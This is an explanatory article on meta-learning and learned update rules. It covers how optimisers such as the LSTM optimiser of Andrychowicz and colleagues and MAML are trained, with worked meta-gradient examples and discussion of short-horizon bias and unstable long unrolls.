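# Learned optimisers and update rules from meta-learning, and how they differ from inferring a biological learning rule

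## What does it mean to learn a learning rule?

A learning rule, or update rule, is the function that turns a learner's latest experience into a change in its parameters. Engineers normally write this function by hand and keep it fixed while a model trains. In meta-learning, or learning to learn, the rule itself is trained. A slower process runs the rule on many problems, measures how well the learner does, and adjusts the rule. Computer scientists use meta-learning to look for better ways to train neural networks and to build agents that pick up new tasks quickly. Neuroscientists use it to model how animals come to learn faster with practice. They also use much of the same mathematics to infer which rule an animal's brain used.

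### Gradient descent

Nearly all of today's neural networks learn by some form of gradient descent. A neural network is a large formula that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label. Its behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, the parameters θ, most of which are weights: the strengths of the connections between the network's units. A loss function f(θ) gives a single number for how badly the network performs with those parameters. The gradient ∇f(θ) lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter grows. Moving the parameters a short way against the gradient therefore lowers the loss:

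θ' = θ − α∇f(θ)

Here θ' stands for the new parameters and α for the step size, also known as the learning rate.

An example with one parameter shows how much the choice of α matters. Let the loss be (θ − 3)², which is lowest at θ = 3 and has the gradient 2(θ − 3). With α = 0.1, the first step from θ = 0 leads to 0.6 and the next to 1.08, and every step removes a fifth of the remaining error. With α = 0.5, the first step lands exactly on 3. With α = 1, the parameter jumps between 0 and 6 forever, and with any larger α it moves further from 3 with every step. The formula does not determine α, so somebody has to choose it.

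Researchers have refined the formula in many ways. Momentum carries part of the earlier steps into the present one, and Adam, a very widely used method, sets a separate step size for each parameter from a record of past gradients. People designed all of these by hand. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, put an adjustable function g in place of the fixed formula:

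θ' = θ + g(∇f(θ), φ)

The new symbol φ stands for the meta-parameters, the numbers that define the rule. If φ is a single number, the step size, then g = −φ∇f(θ) and the rule is ordinary gradient descent with a tunable α. At the other extreme, φ can hold all the weights of a second neural network, which takes the gradient as input and outputs the step, as in the optimiser that Andrychowicz and colleagues trained.

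### Inner loop, outer loop and task distribution

Training φ takes two nested loops. In the inner loop, the rule changes θ to learn one task while φ stays fixed. The outer loop changes φ using results from many tasks.

The parabola is simple enough to do this by hand. Suppose each task is to minimise (θ − a)², with a different a each time, and the inner loop is a single step. That step multiplies the error by (1 − 2φ), so the loss afterwards is (1 − 2φ)² times the squared starting error. Averaging over tasks and differentiating with respect to φ gives the meta-gradient, the derivative of the outer-loop loss with respect to the meta-parameters. Here it is −4(1 − 2φ) times the average squared starting error. It is negative when φ is below 0.5, so gradient descent increases φ, and it is zero at 0.5, where the rule solves every task in one step. This value of φ depends on the curvature that all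 the tasks share, not on any particular a. On a steeper parabola, 4(θ − a)², φ = 0.5 would triple the size of the error at every step.

The collection of tasks, with the probability of meeting each, is the task distribution, written p(τ) for tasks τ. Zucchet, von Oswald and colleagues (2021), in *A contrastive rule for meta-learning*, state the general problem in a form that, in the letters used here, reads:

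minimise over φ the average, for τ drawn from p(τ), of L_eval(θ_τ(φ))

The term θ_τ(φ) is the set of parameters that the inner loop reaches on task τ with the meta-parameters φ. The inner loop reduces a loss on training data, while L_eval measures the result on fresh data from the same task, so a rule that merely memorises its training examples scores badly. (Zucchet and colleagues themselves use θ for the meta-parameters and φ for the model; usage varies across the literature.) A fair test also needs tasks that were kept out of meta-training. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) describes a scheme in which the experimenter freezes φ after meta-training and measures how well the inner loop learns these held-out tasks.

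A learned rule's strengths come from the distribution of tasks it was trained on. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite the No Free Lunch theorems of 1997, according to which no algorithm for combinatorial optimisation does better than a random strategy when averaged over all problems. They take this to mean that the only general way to improve performance is to specialise in a class of problems. Meta-learning specialises by training on a sample of problems from the class, instead of relying on a person to analyse it.

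### Two places for a learned rule

*Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It* (Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2020) divides the methods that don't use fixed gradient descent in the inner loop into two families. In the first, an explicit function, like g above, changes a network's weights. In the second, learning takes place in the activity of a recurrent network whose weights stay fixed.

A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and feeds its own activity back into itself. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, give the standard equation:

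s_t = σ(W_R s_{t−1} + W_I x_t)

The vector s_t holds the activity of the units at time t, x_t is the current input, W_R and W_I are tables of weights, and σ is a fixed function, often one that maps each number into a limited range. After training, the weights are fixed and s_t is the only part of the network that still changes, so it has to hold whatever the network retains about the sequence so far.

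To learn a task from examples, such a network needs to receive feedback as an input. Often, each new question comes with the correct answer to the previous one. Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001), in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, tested this on the sixteen functions that take two true-or-false values and return one, such as AND, OR and XOR. They showed a network 100 such functions in random order, with 256 random examples of each, and repeated the whole set 800 times, giving the outer loop about 20 million examples. After its weights were frozen, the network needed only about ten examples to get a new function right. Its error rose sharply each time the function changed, then fell again. A larger network learned quadratic functions of two variables from 30 to 35 examples.

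Younger and colleagues also examined what the units were doing. In the true-or-false case, four memory cells held a binary code for the sixteen possible functions. The network learned quickly by identifying which of these functions it had been given, a method that would not work for any other kind of problem. The network for quadratics kept continuous values, along with a signal that shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples seen. The researchers believed this signal gave early errors more influence, much as a decreasing step size would.

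Training a recurrent network calls for backpropagation through time. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute a gradient, applies the chain rule from the output back to each weight. Backpropagation through time treats the recurrent network as a chain of copies, one per time step and all with the same weights, and works backwards from the last copy to the first. Over long chains the gradient tends to shrink towards zero, because each step back multiplies it by a factor that is often smaller than one. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, reduces this problem with memory cells that hold a value until learned gates let it change. The LSTM was the only design Younger and colleagues tried that succeeded on all the tasks.

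The same procedure works for explicit update rules. An inner loop is also a chain of steps, where θ is the changing state and φ is the set of weights shared by every step. Working backwards along the chain gives the meta-gradient. Zucchet and colleagues point out that this requires storing every intermediate θ, and computing second derivatives if the inner steps themselves use gradients. They consider both requirements hard to reconcile with what biologists know about synapses.

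Where the rule is stored affects what kind of rule is likely to emerge. A recurrent network of 100 units can store what it learns about a task in 100 activities and the rule in about 10,000 recurrent weights. Kirsch and Schmidhuber argue that this imbalance encourages overfitting, with the weights encoding solutions to the training tasks instead of a general way of learning. An explicit rule can reverse the imbalance, since one small function can update every weight in a large network. Kirsch and Schmidhuber's own design has features of both families. It replaces each weight of a network with a tiny LSTM, and these LSTMs share about 2,400 meta-parameters, while about 257,000 numbers change during learning.

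### Learning from reward

Unlike the examples so far, reinforcement learning doesn't need anyone to supply the right answers. An agent observes the state s of its environment, takes an action a and receives a numerical reward r. Its policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) defines the aim as finding a policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with a reward t steps from the start multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

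Many reinforcement learning algorithms also estimate the value V(s) of a state, meaning the return that the agent can expect from there on. After moving to a new state s', the agent can check the estimate against what happened. The discrepancy is the prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s') − V(s)

A positive δ means the outcome was better than expected, and a simple rule then raises the estimate by ηδ, where η is a learning rate. If a rat values a lever at 0.5, presses it and gets a reward worth 1, with no further reward to come, the prediction error is 0.5. With η = 0.2, the value rises to 0.6. This is also an update rule, and η is its meta-parameter.

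In meta-reinforcement learning, the tasks usually share their states and actions but differ in what earns reward or in what the actions do. The inner loop is all or part of a reinforcement learning algorithm. Beck and colleagues note that the outer loop needs much more data than ordinary training, and that the resulting algorithm may generalise less widely. In return, the algorithm learns new tasks like those it was trained on from far less experience.

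### Early history

The classic demonstration of learning to learn is an experiment that the psychologist Harry Harlow reported in 1949. His monkeys chose between two objects, one of which was always rewarded regardless of its position, and after a few trials a new pair replaced the old. A monkey can only guess on the first trial with a new pair, so its choice on the second shows whether it learned from the first. Medin (1972), in *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys*, reports that the monkeys chose correctly on 52% of second trials over the first 8 problems, and on more than 90% over the last 112 of the 344. Harlow called this change learning set formation. Some theorists explained it by saying that the monkeys had acquired a strategy, such as staying with an object that was rewarded and leaving one that was not. Medin thought the evidence better fitted a simpler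 process, in which expectations of reward generalise from one problem's objects to the next.

Work on learning to learn in machines began in the 1980s. Schmidhuber (1987), in *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, proposed systems that apply their learning strategies to those same strategies, using evolutionary pressure instead of gradient descent, though he conceded that the computers of the day were too weak to demonstrate this properly. Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier (1990), in *Learning a synaptic learning rule*, defined the rule as a function with adjustable parameters, which gradient descent or a genetic algorithm could tune. Many neurons shared the same function, and it used only information available at the synapse. Cotter and Conwell (1990), in *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, proved that recurrent networks with fixed weights can approximate learning algorithms that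 change weights, so a system can learn without changing its synapses. They made their example by converting a network that learned by backpropagation. In 2001, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell showed in *Learning to Learn Using Gradient Descent*, and in the companion paper with the true-or-false functions, that such a network does not have to be built by hand. Any recurrent network with random weights already learns, though very poorly, and ordinary gradient descent on those weights can improve how it learns.

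### Two questions

In *Learning algorithms and fixed dynamics* (1991), Cotter and Conwell suggested that understanding a physiological network may require finding the values of fixed parameters spread throughout it. Finding those values is a different task from training a good learner. In *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence*, Wang (2020) describes neuroscience as trying to discover what already exists, and AI research as trying to engineer a learning system from scratch.

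Learning a learning rule can mean finding a rule that learns well or inferring the rule that a particular learner used. The value update with its learning rate η can serve either purpose. An engineer runs it on thousands of tasks and adjusts η until the agent collects as much reward as possible. A neuroscientist with a record of one rat's choices runs the same formula on the rewards the rat received, and adjusts η until the formula gives the highest probability to the choices the rat made. Both can adjust η by differentiating a score through a long run of updates, but they may well arrive at different values because the rat need not learn in the best possible way.

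## How is an optimiser trained by gradient descent?

The engineer's version of the problem took its modern form in June 2016, when Andrychowicz and colleagues, a team largely at Google DeepMind, trained a small recurrent network to train other networks. Later learned optimisers are mostly variations on their design. As in the general formula for a learned rule, the optimiser adds an update to the parameters of the optimisee, the model in training, at each step t: θ(t+1) = θ(t) + g(t). A recurrent network m, whose weights are the meta-parameters φ, computes g(t) from the current gradient and from its own state h:

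(g(t), h(t+1)) = m(∇f(θ(t)), h(t), φ)

A state lets the rule give different steps for the same gradient, depending on earlier gradients, as in momentum and Adam.

The outer loop runs this optimiser on one function f after another and adjusts φ. Andrychowicz and colleagues made these adjustments with Adam, a hand-designed optimiser.

### The outer loss

An obvious score for an optimiser is the loss it reaches at the end of the run, f(θ(T)), averaged over tasks. Andrychowicz and colleagues used a more general one:

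L(φ) = average over f of [w(1) f(θ(1)) + w(2) f(θ(2)) + … + w(T) f(θ(T))]

The weights w(t) set how much the loss after each step counts. Setting w(T) to 1 and the others to 0 gives the obvious score, the loss after the final step T, but the researchers set every weight to 1.

They weighted the loss at every step equally to make training efficient. If only the final loss counts, the outer loop gets no direct signal about whether an earlier step was good, and the whole gradient has to be carried back from the last step. This is a bigger problem when limited memory forces the unroll to be cut short. In most of their experiments, each inner run lasted 100 steps, but they unrolled the optimiser for only 20 steps at a time, so backpropagation through time stopped at the edge of each 20-step piece. Equal weights give every piece a meta-gradient, whereas with all the weight on step 100, the first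 four pieces would contain no loss and contribute nothing to training the optimiser.

Equal weights also change what counts as a good optimiser. Suppose one optimiser brings the loss down to 0.2 at once and then stalls, while another stays at 0.5 for 50 steps and then reaches 0.1. Over 100 steps, the losses add up to 20 for the first and 30 for the second, so the sum favours the optimiser that ends with twice the loss. In the reviews that the machine learning conference NIPS (2016) published alongside the paper, one reviewer thought that equal weights reward quick convergence but may concentrate training on the beginning of a run, where most of the improvement happens. Truncating the unroll further biases training towards early gains.

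### A meta-gradient worked out by hand

A small example shows what backpropagation through an unroll computes. The loss is f(θ) = θ²/2, so its gradient is θ. The update rule is ordinary gradient descent, with the step size α = 0.1 as its only meta-parameter. Starting from θ = 1, the first step gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.81, where the loss is 0.328. For now, the meta-objective is this final loss alone.

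Raising α slightly would change the final θ in two ways:

- Both steps would get longer. The gradients at the two steps were 1 and 0.9, so this effect lowers the final θ at a rate of 1.9 per unit of α.
- The longer first step would leave θ closer to zero, where the gradient is smaller, so the second step would lose some of its length. This gives back 0.1, which is α times the rate at which the second gradient shrinks.

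The total is −1.8. Multiplying by the slope of the loss at the end point, 0.81, gives the exact meta-gradient, −1.458. The meta-gradient is negative, so the outer loop should raise α. An outer step of size 0.1 moves α to about 0.246, and two inner steps with the new α bring the loss to about 0.162, half its previous value.

The effect on the second gradient depends on how the gradient changes as θ moves, which is a second derivative of f. For an optimisee with thousands of parameters, second derivatives add considerably to the computation in each outer step. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore left this path out. They treated the optimisee's gradients as if they did not depend on φ, although φ affects them through the earlier updates. In the example, the shortcut gives −1.9 × 0.81 = −1.539, about 6% too large. This moves α to 0.254 and gives a slightly lower loss than the exact gradient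 would, because α is still far below its best value of 1.

If the step size is too large, the same shortcut can give a meta-gradient with the wrong sign. At α = 1.5, the first step overshoots to −0.5 and the second lands on 0.25. The exact meta-gradient is 0.25, which means α should decrease, but the shortcut gives −0.125. An outer loop that followed the shortcut would push α up towards 2, where θ jumps between 1 and −1 and never improves. Including the loss after each step, rather than only the final loss, fixes this. The starting point doesn't depend on α, so the shortcut is exact for the first step, and the loss after that step adds 0.5 to the meta-gradient. The shortcut's total becomes 0.375, which has the correct sign, and for this function the sign is then correct at every α. Weighting the two losses equally can therefore compensate for some of the shortcut's error, although nothing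 guarantees this for a real network.

In *Guarantees for Tuning the Step Size using a Learning-to-Learn Approach*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2020) proved that when the meta-parameter is a step size and the loss being optimised is quadratic, the meta-gradient of the simplest outer loss explodes or vanishes.

The outer step size in the example, 0.1, also had to be chosen. Andrychowicz and colleagues chose theirs by random search. Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Descent*, proposed learning it by gradient descent as well, along with the step size of that process, and so on upwards. They found that as more levels are added, the result depends much less on the numbers chosen at the top.

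### One small network for every parameter

The optimiser has to produce an update for every parameter of the optimisee, and even a small network has thousands. A classifier for images of 28 by 28 pixels with a single hidden layer of 20 units has about 16,000. An optimiser built as a recurrent network with one unit per parameter would need about 250 million recurrent weights.

Andrychowicz and colleagues avoided this by applying one small network to each parameter separately. Their optimiser is an LSTM with two layers of 20 units that takes in a parameter's gradient and outputs its update. Each parameter has its own copy of the LSTM. The copies share their weights φ, but each has its own state because it has received different gradients. A standard LSTM of this size has about 5,000 weights, however many parameters the optimisee has. Adam has the same structure, with one formula for all parameters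 and a separate running record for each.

The LSTM keeps a running record of 80 numbers per parameter, a memory cell and an output for each of its 40 units, whereas Adam keeps two.

A rule that works on each parameter alone can't account for how parameters interact. If two weights affect the loss only through their sum, for example, a good step for one depends on the step for the other. Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried versions in which the LSTMs share averages or a common memory. The version with a common memory can in principle reproduce BFGS, a classical method that uses past gradients to estimate the loss function's curvature. One of the NIPS reviewers said these additions brought no significant gain.

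The size of the gradients caused a more practical difficulty. Gradients in different layers can differ by factors of thousands, and a neural network tends to ignore small variations in its input when other inputs are large. The researchers replaced each gradient with two numbers:

- if the gradient's absolute value is at least e^(−10), or about 0.000045: its natural logarithm divided by 10, and its sign;
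- if it is smaller: −1, and the gradient multiplied by e^10, or about 22,000.

A gradient of 0.01 becomes (−0.46, 1) and one of 0.0001 becomes (−0.92, 1), so a hundredfold difference in the gradient becomes a twofold difference in the first number. A separate case handles gradients near zero, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity as the gradient approaches zero. The researchers also multiplied the LSTM's output by 0.1 when training digit classifiers. Rescaling the inputs by a suitable constant also worked, though slightly less well on some problems. A NIPS reviewer objected that hand-tuning the scaling for each problem seems at odds with the aim of removing handcrafting from the optimiser.

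### The experiments of 2016

Andrychowicz and colleagues compared their optimiser with plain gradient descent, Nesterov's version of momentum, RMSprop (a relative of Adam) and Adam. For each, they searched for the learning rate that gave the best final result on the problem and left other settings at their defaults. To guard against overfitting in the outer loop, they regularly froze φ, measured the optimiser on validation problems, and ran a final test of the best version on new problems.

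The first experiments used random quadratic functions of ten variables, f(θ) = ‖Wθ − y‖², with new random entries in W and y for each task. On new functions from the same distribution, the learned optimiser reduced the loss much faster than any of the four optimisers it was compared with.

The next test used a network with one hidden layer of 20 units, trained to recognise the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. The task distribution was very narrow because the architecture and data stayed the same, and runs differed only in the starting weights and the random choice of images. The learned optimiser clearly outperformed the optimisers it was compared with over 100 steps, and it stayed ahead when the runs were extended to 200. These runs are short. Each step used 128 images, so, as one reviewer pointed out, 100 steps cover about a fifth of the 60,000 training images, while ordinary training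 passes through the whole set many times.

The researchers then used the same optimiser, without further meta-training, on networks it had not been trained on. It still beat the hand-designed methods on a network with 40 hidden units instead of 20, and on one with two hidden layers instead of one. But it could no longer train the network properly when they changed the activation function, the fixed function that each unit applies to its input. They kept the digits and the network size the same but replaced the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends, with ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

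ReLU units are not inherently hard to optimise, as the next experiment shows. The researchers trained another optimiser on a convolutional network, a type designed for images, that used ReLU throughout and classified the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. A single LSTM didn't work for both the convolutional and the fully connected layers, so they gave each type its own. This optimiser trained the network much faster than the hand-designed methods did. Another version, meta-trained only on classes absent from the test, did almost as well. Transfer therefore seems to depend more on whether the loss function behaves as it did in meta-training than on what the images show. The digit optimiser had been meta-trained only on sigmoid networks, and φ was fitted to them. Similarly, the best step size for one parabola overshoots on a steeper one.

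The optimiser generalised most widely in neural style transfer, a task outside classification. The parameters in this task are the pixel values of an image, and the loss measures how well the image combines the content of one picture with the style of another. The researchers trained the optimiser on one style and 64 × 64 images, which have 12,288 parameters each. It still performed very well on a new style and images with four times as many parameters.

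The learned optimiser's updates were larger than those plain gradient descent or Adam would have made at the same points. They showed a kind of momentum, apparently with a shorter memory than Adam's, and sometimes went in the opposite direction from Adam's step.

The NIPS reviewers liked the idea, but several doubted that it was practical yet. One argued that hand-designed methods work on almost any differentiable problem and need almost no further computation once the gradient is known, and that the learned optimiser gives up both of these great advantages. This reviewer thought the learned optimiser was most promising for people who have to solve the same kind of problem thousands of times. Another wrote that the paper had not shown that training an optimiser takes less work than tuning an ordinary one. A third traced the idea to the recurrent networks of 2001, which had already learned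 to learn quadratic functions, and thought the new part was steering the search towards rules that use gradients.

### Training the optimiser by reinforcement learning

In the same month, Li and Malik (2016), in *Learning to Optimize*, instead trained an optimiser by treating optimisation as a reinforcement learning problem. The policy is the update rule, and the action is the next step. The state is the optimisee's current position, plus the gradients and changes in loss from the previous 25 steps. Training aims to minimise the sum of the losses at each position over the run. Andrychowicz and colleagues obtained the same sum with equal weights, but Li and Malik chose it to encourage fast convergence.

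For the outer loop they used guided policy search, a method from robotics. It alternates between two stages:

1. It samples runs of the present optimiser and fits a simple local model of how the state changes after each step. From this model it calculates a better sequence of steps.
2. It trains a neural network to reproduce those steps from the recent gradients and losses alone.

Li and Malik used a network with one hidden layer of 50 units and first trained it to imitate gradient descent with well-tuned momentum. The outer loop never has to differentiate through the optimisee's training run. The fitted model also includes, at least approximately, how each step changes the later gradients, a dependence that Andrychowicz and colleagues left out.

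Li and Malik first tested their learned optimiser on tiny problems, the largest of which was training a neural network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs (12 parameters in all). On that problem, it reached clearly lower losses than gradient descent, momentum and two classical methods, conjugate gradient and L-BFGS (a version of BFGS that needs less memory). Its advantage was smaller on easier problems. In logistic regression, where the loss function has a single valley, L-BFGS reached a slightly lower final loss, although Li and Malik had excluded the 6% of test problems on which L-BFGS or conjugate gradient failed.

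Part of guided policy search takes time proportional to the cube of the number of dimensions, which rules out networks of ordinary size. *Learning to Optimize Neural Nets* (Li and Malik, 2017) solved this by treating all the weights within a layer alike, so both groups relied on sharing one rule among many parameters. Li and Malik meta-trained an optimiser on a single problem, a small network that classified MNIST digits, with runs of 400 steps. The optimiser then trained networks on photographs of faces and on two sets of colour images faster than seven hand-designed methods. It still outperformed them on a network with about eight times as many parameters, despite some oscillation.

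Li and Malik used the method of Andrychowicz and colleagues to train an optimiser on the same problem, and it transferred badly. It did well on the colour images but could not reach the minimum on the faces. On the larger network it diverged slowly on two of the three datasets, and with noisier gradients it diverged quickly. Li and Malik were comparing it with their own method, and their 400-step runs were four times as long as those in the original digit experiment. The comparison doesn't show which of their differences caused the gap in performance, because the two optimisers had different inputs and architectures as well as different outer loops.

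The two groups also had different aims. In the conference version of their first paper, Li and Malik (2017) describe the optimiser of Andrychowicz and colleagues as task-dependent, because they trained and tested it on the same family of tasks. Li and Malik wanted a rule that captures how a type of model behaves, such as the piecewise linear form of ReLU networks, and nothing about any particular dataset. They call learning which parameter values suit a family of tasks "learning what to learn", as opposed to "learning how to learn".

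### Learning a starting point instead

The best-known method for learning what to learn keeps ordinary gradient descent and changes only where it begins. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, called it MAML. With one inner step, it chooses the starting parameters θ(0) to

minimise over θ(0) the average, over tasks, of L(θ(0) − α∇L(θ(0)))

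where each task has its own loss L, and the gradient and the final loss use different examples from it. The meta-parameters here are the starting weights themselves. MAML adds no second network, and a person can still choose α.

The parabolas (θ − a)², with a different a for each task, show how learning a starting point differs from learning an update rule. The best step size is 0.5, as before, wherever the minima lie. The best starting point is the mean of the a's, whatever the curvature. If the minima in meta-training lay between 4 and 6, a learned start of 5 is already close to the minimum on similar tasks, but it doesn't help on a new task whose minimum is at 50. The learned step size still works on that task but fails on steeper parabolas, where the learned start is still just as useful.

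For parabolas, MAML and ordinary training on all the tasks together both lead to the mean. In a neural network the two can differ greatly, as Finn and colleagues showed with sine waves of varying height and phase. A network trained on all the waves together gets contradictory target outputs for the same input, and it could not adapt properly to a new wave from five points, whereas the MAML network could. Even when all the points lay in one half of the input range, the MAML network inferred the shape of the wave in the other half. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) points out that the designer has to fix the number of inner steps in advance, but Finn and colleagues found that a network trained with one inner step kept improving when it took more.

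MAML's meta-gradient also contains second derivatives, and Finn and colleagues tried leaving them out. They tested both versions on telling apart five kinds of object in miniImageNet photographs after one example of each, where guessing gives 20% accuracy. Accuracy was 48.7% with the second derivatives and 48.1% without, a difference well within the margin of error, and the version without them ran about a third faster.

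An update rule seems to be more sensitive to the omission than a starting point is. *Stateless Neural Meta-Learning using Second-Order Gradients* (Huisman, Plaat and van Rijn, 2021) offers an explanation. Moving a starting point towards the place where training ended is enough to improve it, and the gradient there usually gives the right direction. An update rule produces a sequence of steps, each of which changes the gradients that the rule receives next. An outer loop that ignores this can't account for how an early step affects later ones.

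They tested the idea on a method by Ravi and Larochelle from 2017, which learns a starting point and an LSTM update rule together but omits the second derivatives. Huisman and colleagues proved that this method can reproduce MAML exactly. The LSTM's memory cells hold the optimisee's weights, and if its gates keep the old weights in full and admit the negative gradient at a constant rate α, the result is gradient descent. In practice, though, it scored lower than MAML. They then improved it, and also built a simpler method, TURTLE, in which a network without a state computes the updates. These are the accuracies they measured on miniImageNet with five classes:

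| Method | Update rule within a task | One example per class | Five examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravi and Larochelle's LSTM | learned, second derivatives omitted | 45% | 61% |
| Improved LSTM | learned, second derivatives included | 48% | 63% |
| MAML | gradient descent | 47% | 63% |
| TURTLE | learned, second derivatives included | 48% | 64% |

The improved LSTM also received unscaled gradients, so the second derivatives may not account for the whole gain. Huisman and colleagues tested their effect separately by leaving them out of TURTLE and MAML and changing nothing else. On sine waves, TURTLE did clearly worse without them, while MAML did hardly any worse.

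The example with α = 1.5 suggests one possible reason why the optimiser of Andrychowicz and colleagues worked so well without them. Their outer loss counted every step, whereas the methods in the table count only the loss at the end, which is the case where the shortcut could reverse the sign of the meta-gradient. Nobody in these studies tested that explanation.

With a good starting point, a learned update rule adds only about one percentage point to MAML's accuracy here. The gain was larger on unfamiliar data. When Huisman and colleagues trained both methods on miniImageNet and tested them on photographs of birds, TURTLE reached 42% accuracy with one example per class and MAML reached 39%. A complete run with one example per class took about six hours for TURTLE and nearly as long for MAML with second derivatives. Leaving out the second derivatives cut MAML's time to three hours with almost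 no loss of accuracy, but TURTLE can't match that saving.

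## What makes a learned optimiser hard to train?

The inner loops described so far ran from a single step to a few hundred, but an ordinary neural network takes many thousands of steps to train. The outer loop also needs thousands of updates. If each one required a full training run, meta-training would take thousands of times as much computation as the training it is supposed to speed up. Researchers therefore used short unrolls and hoped the resulting rule would keep working in longer runs. It often doesn't, because the best rule for a short run is usually not the best for a long one. Longer unrolls are also hard to use because the meta-gradient vanishes or grows too large.

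### Short unrolls select the wrong rule

Take the loss f(θ) = (θ₁² + 0.01θ₂²)/2, which has a curvature of 1 in one direction and 0.01 in the other. Each step of gradient descent multiplies θ₁ by 1 − α and θ₂ by 1 − 0.01α. These are the losses for two step sizes, starting from (1, 1):

| Steps taken | Loss with α = 1 | Loss with α = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.41 |
| 30 | 0.0027 | 0.0025 |
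| 100 | 0.00067 | 0.00011 |

On a quadratic loss with a curvature of 1 in a steep direction and 0.01 in a flat one, gradient descent with a step size of 1 removes the steep error immediately but reduces the flat error by only 1% per step. A step size of 1.9 overshoots in the steep direction every time but makes almost twice as much progress in the flat one. An outer loop that minimised the loss after one step would therefore learn a step size of almost exactly 1, while one that minimised the loss after 100 steps would learn about 1.94.

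Weighting every step equally, as Andrychowicz and colleagues did, makes the bias in this example worse. The first step with α = 1.9 adds 0.41 to the sum, which is more than the total of about 0.25 that α = 1 would reach in an endless run. The smaller step size therefore gives the lower sum however long the unroll is.

*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) named this problem and analysed when it arises. The example above depends on using one step size for the whole run. If an optimiser can choose a new step size and momentum at every step, it loses nothing on a noise-free quadratic by looking only one step ahead. But real training is noisy because each gradient comes from a small random batch of data. Wu and colleagues modelled this with a quadratic whose minimum moves at random from step to step. The noise makes θ jitter in the steep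 directions, and larger steps make it jitter more. A smaller step size reduces the jitter and lowers the loss immediately, but it almost stops progress in the flat directions.

One study compared schedules for step size and momentum on a noisy quadratic with 1,000 dimensions. After 250 steps, the schedule that minimised the loss one step ahead had reached a loss of 63.86, while the one optimised for the loss at step 250 had reached 4.25. The second schedule kept the step size high for about 50 steps, during which the loss in the steepest directions hardly fell, and then reduced the step size.

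The effect was also large in a real network. Wu and colleagues tuned a decaying learning rate for a small MNIST classifier, using unrolls of different lengths. After 20,000 training steps, training loss was more than a thousand times as high with the schedule tuned on 100-step unrolls as with the one tuned on 20,000-step unrolls, though classification error differed less drastically. A learned optimiser may have no explicit learning rate, but the same bias can affect it because its updates can still shrink over time.

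Dividing a long run into segments does not solve the problem, because it can give the wrong meta-gradient. In the two-step example from the previous section, the exact meta-gradient was −1.458. If each step is a separate segment, the second starts from θ = 0.9 as though that value did not depend on α. The meta-gradient of the final loss is then −0.729, half the correct value. With more steps, even the sign can be wrong. In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018) tuned Adam's learning rate over runs of 10,000 steps, starting close to the best value. Short segments lowered the learning rate and made the outer loss worse, whereas segments of 1,000 steps or more correctly raised the learning rate.

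### Long unrolls make the meta-gradient vanish or explode

For gradient descent with step size α, the meta-gradient of the final loss is a sum with one term for each step i:

−∇f(θ(T)) · (I − αH(T−1)) … (I − αH(i+1)) ∇f(θ(i))

H(j) is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at step j, and I is the identity matrix. Each bracket describes how one step changes a small displacement in θ. The term for the first step contains nearly as many brackets as there are steps, so it shrinks or grows exponentially with the length of the run unless the brackets roughly preserve the displacement's size.

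With f = θ²/2, every bracket is 1 − α. After 100 steps from θ = 1, the derivative of the final loss with respect to α has a magnitude of about 8 × 10⁻⁸ at α = 0.1 and about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ at α = 2.1. An outer loop with a step size of 0.1 would change α = 0.1 by less than 10⁻⁸, but would move α = 2.1 to below −10⁹.

In a neural network, the brackets change from step to step, and the outer loss can become extremely jagged. Metz and colleagues illustrated this with the loss (w − 4)(w − 3)w², which has two valleys. Starting from w = −1.2, gradient descent with low momentum settles in the nearer valley, and with more momentum it reaches the deeper one. With still more, it swings between the two before settling in either. After many steps, a tiny change in momentum can decide which valley it ends in, so the final loss almost jumps as momentum varies. Similarly, when they trained a small network with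 Adam, learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484 led to very different parameters within 40 steps.

*Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) examined an optimiser that was itself a small neural network. For some values of its meta-parameters φ, the variance of the meta-gradient grew only modestly with the length of the unroll, and for others it grew exponentially. These results are for one direction in the space of meta-parameters, which the team picked from ten candidates to show the instability. Many other directions were well behaved. Where the variance grows exponentially, averaging more samples soon takes too much computation.

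The team also tested two common remedies on a simulated walking robot, which poses the same mathematical problem. The first, gradient clipping, caps the size of the gradient, but no setting produced a working policy. The second, truncated backpropagation, worked only for a narrow range of segment lengths.

### Evolution strategies

An outer loop can also estimate the meta-gradient without differentiating through the run. Evolution strategies, a family of methods from the 1970s, perturb φ at random and compare the outcomes. In the two-step example, moving α from 0.1 to 0.15 gives a final loss of 0.261, and moving it to 0.05 gives 0.407. Dividing the difference in loss by the difference in step size gives a slope of about −1.46, very close to the exact meta-gradient.

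With many meta-parameters, the method draws a random vector ε, each entry of which has standard deviation σ. It runs the inner loop once with φ + ε and once with φ − ε, and calculates

ε [L(φ + ε) − L(φ − ε)] / (2σ²)

where L is the outer loss. The average over many draws is the gradient of a smoothed outer loss, in which the value at each φ is an average over nearby values. Smoothing blurs the near-jumps, and the method needs no record of the intermediate steps.

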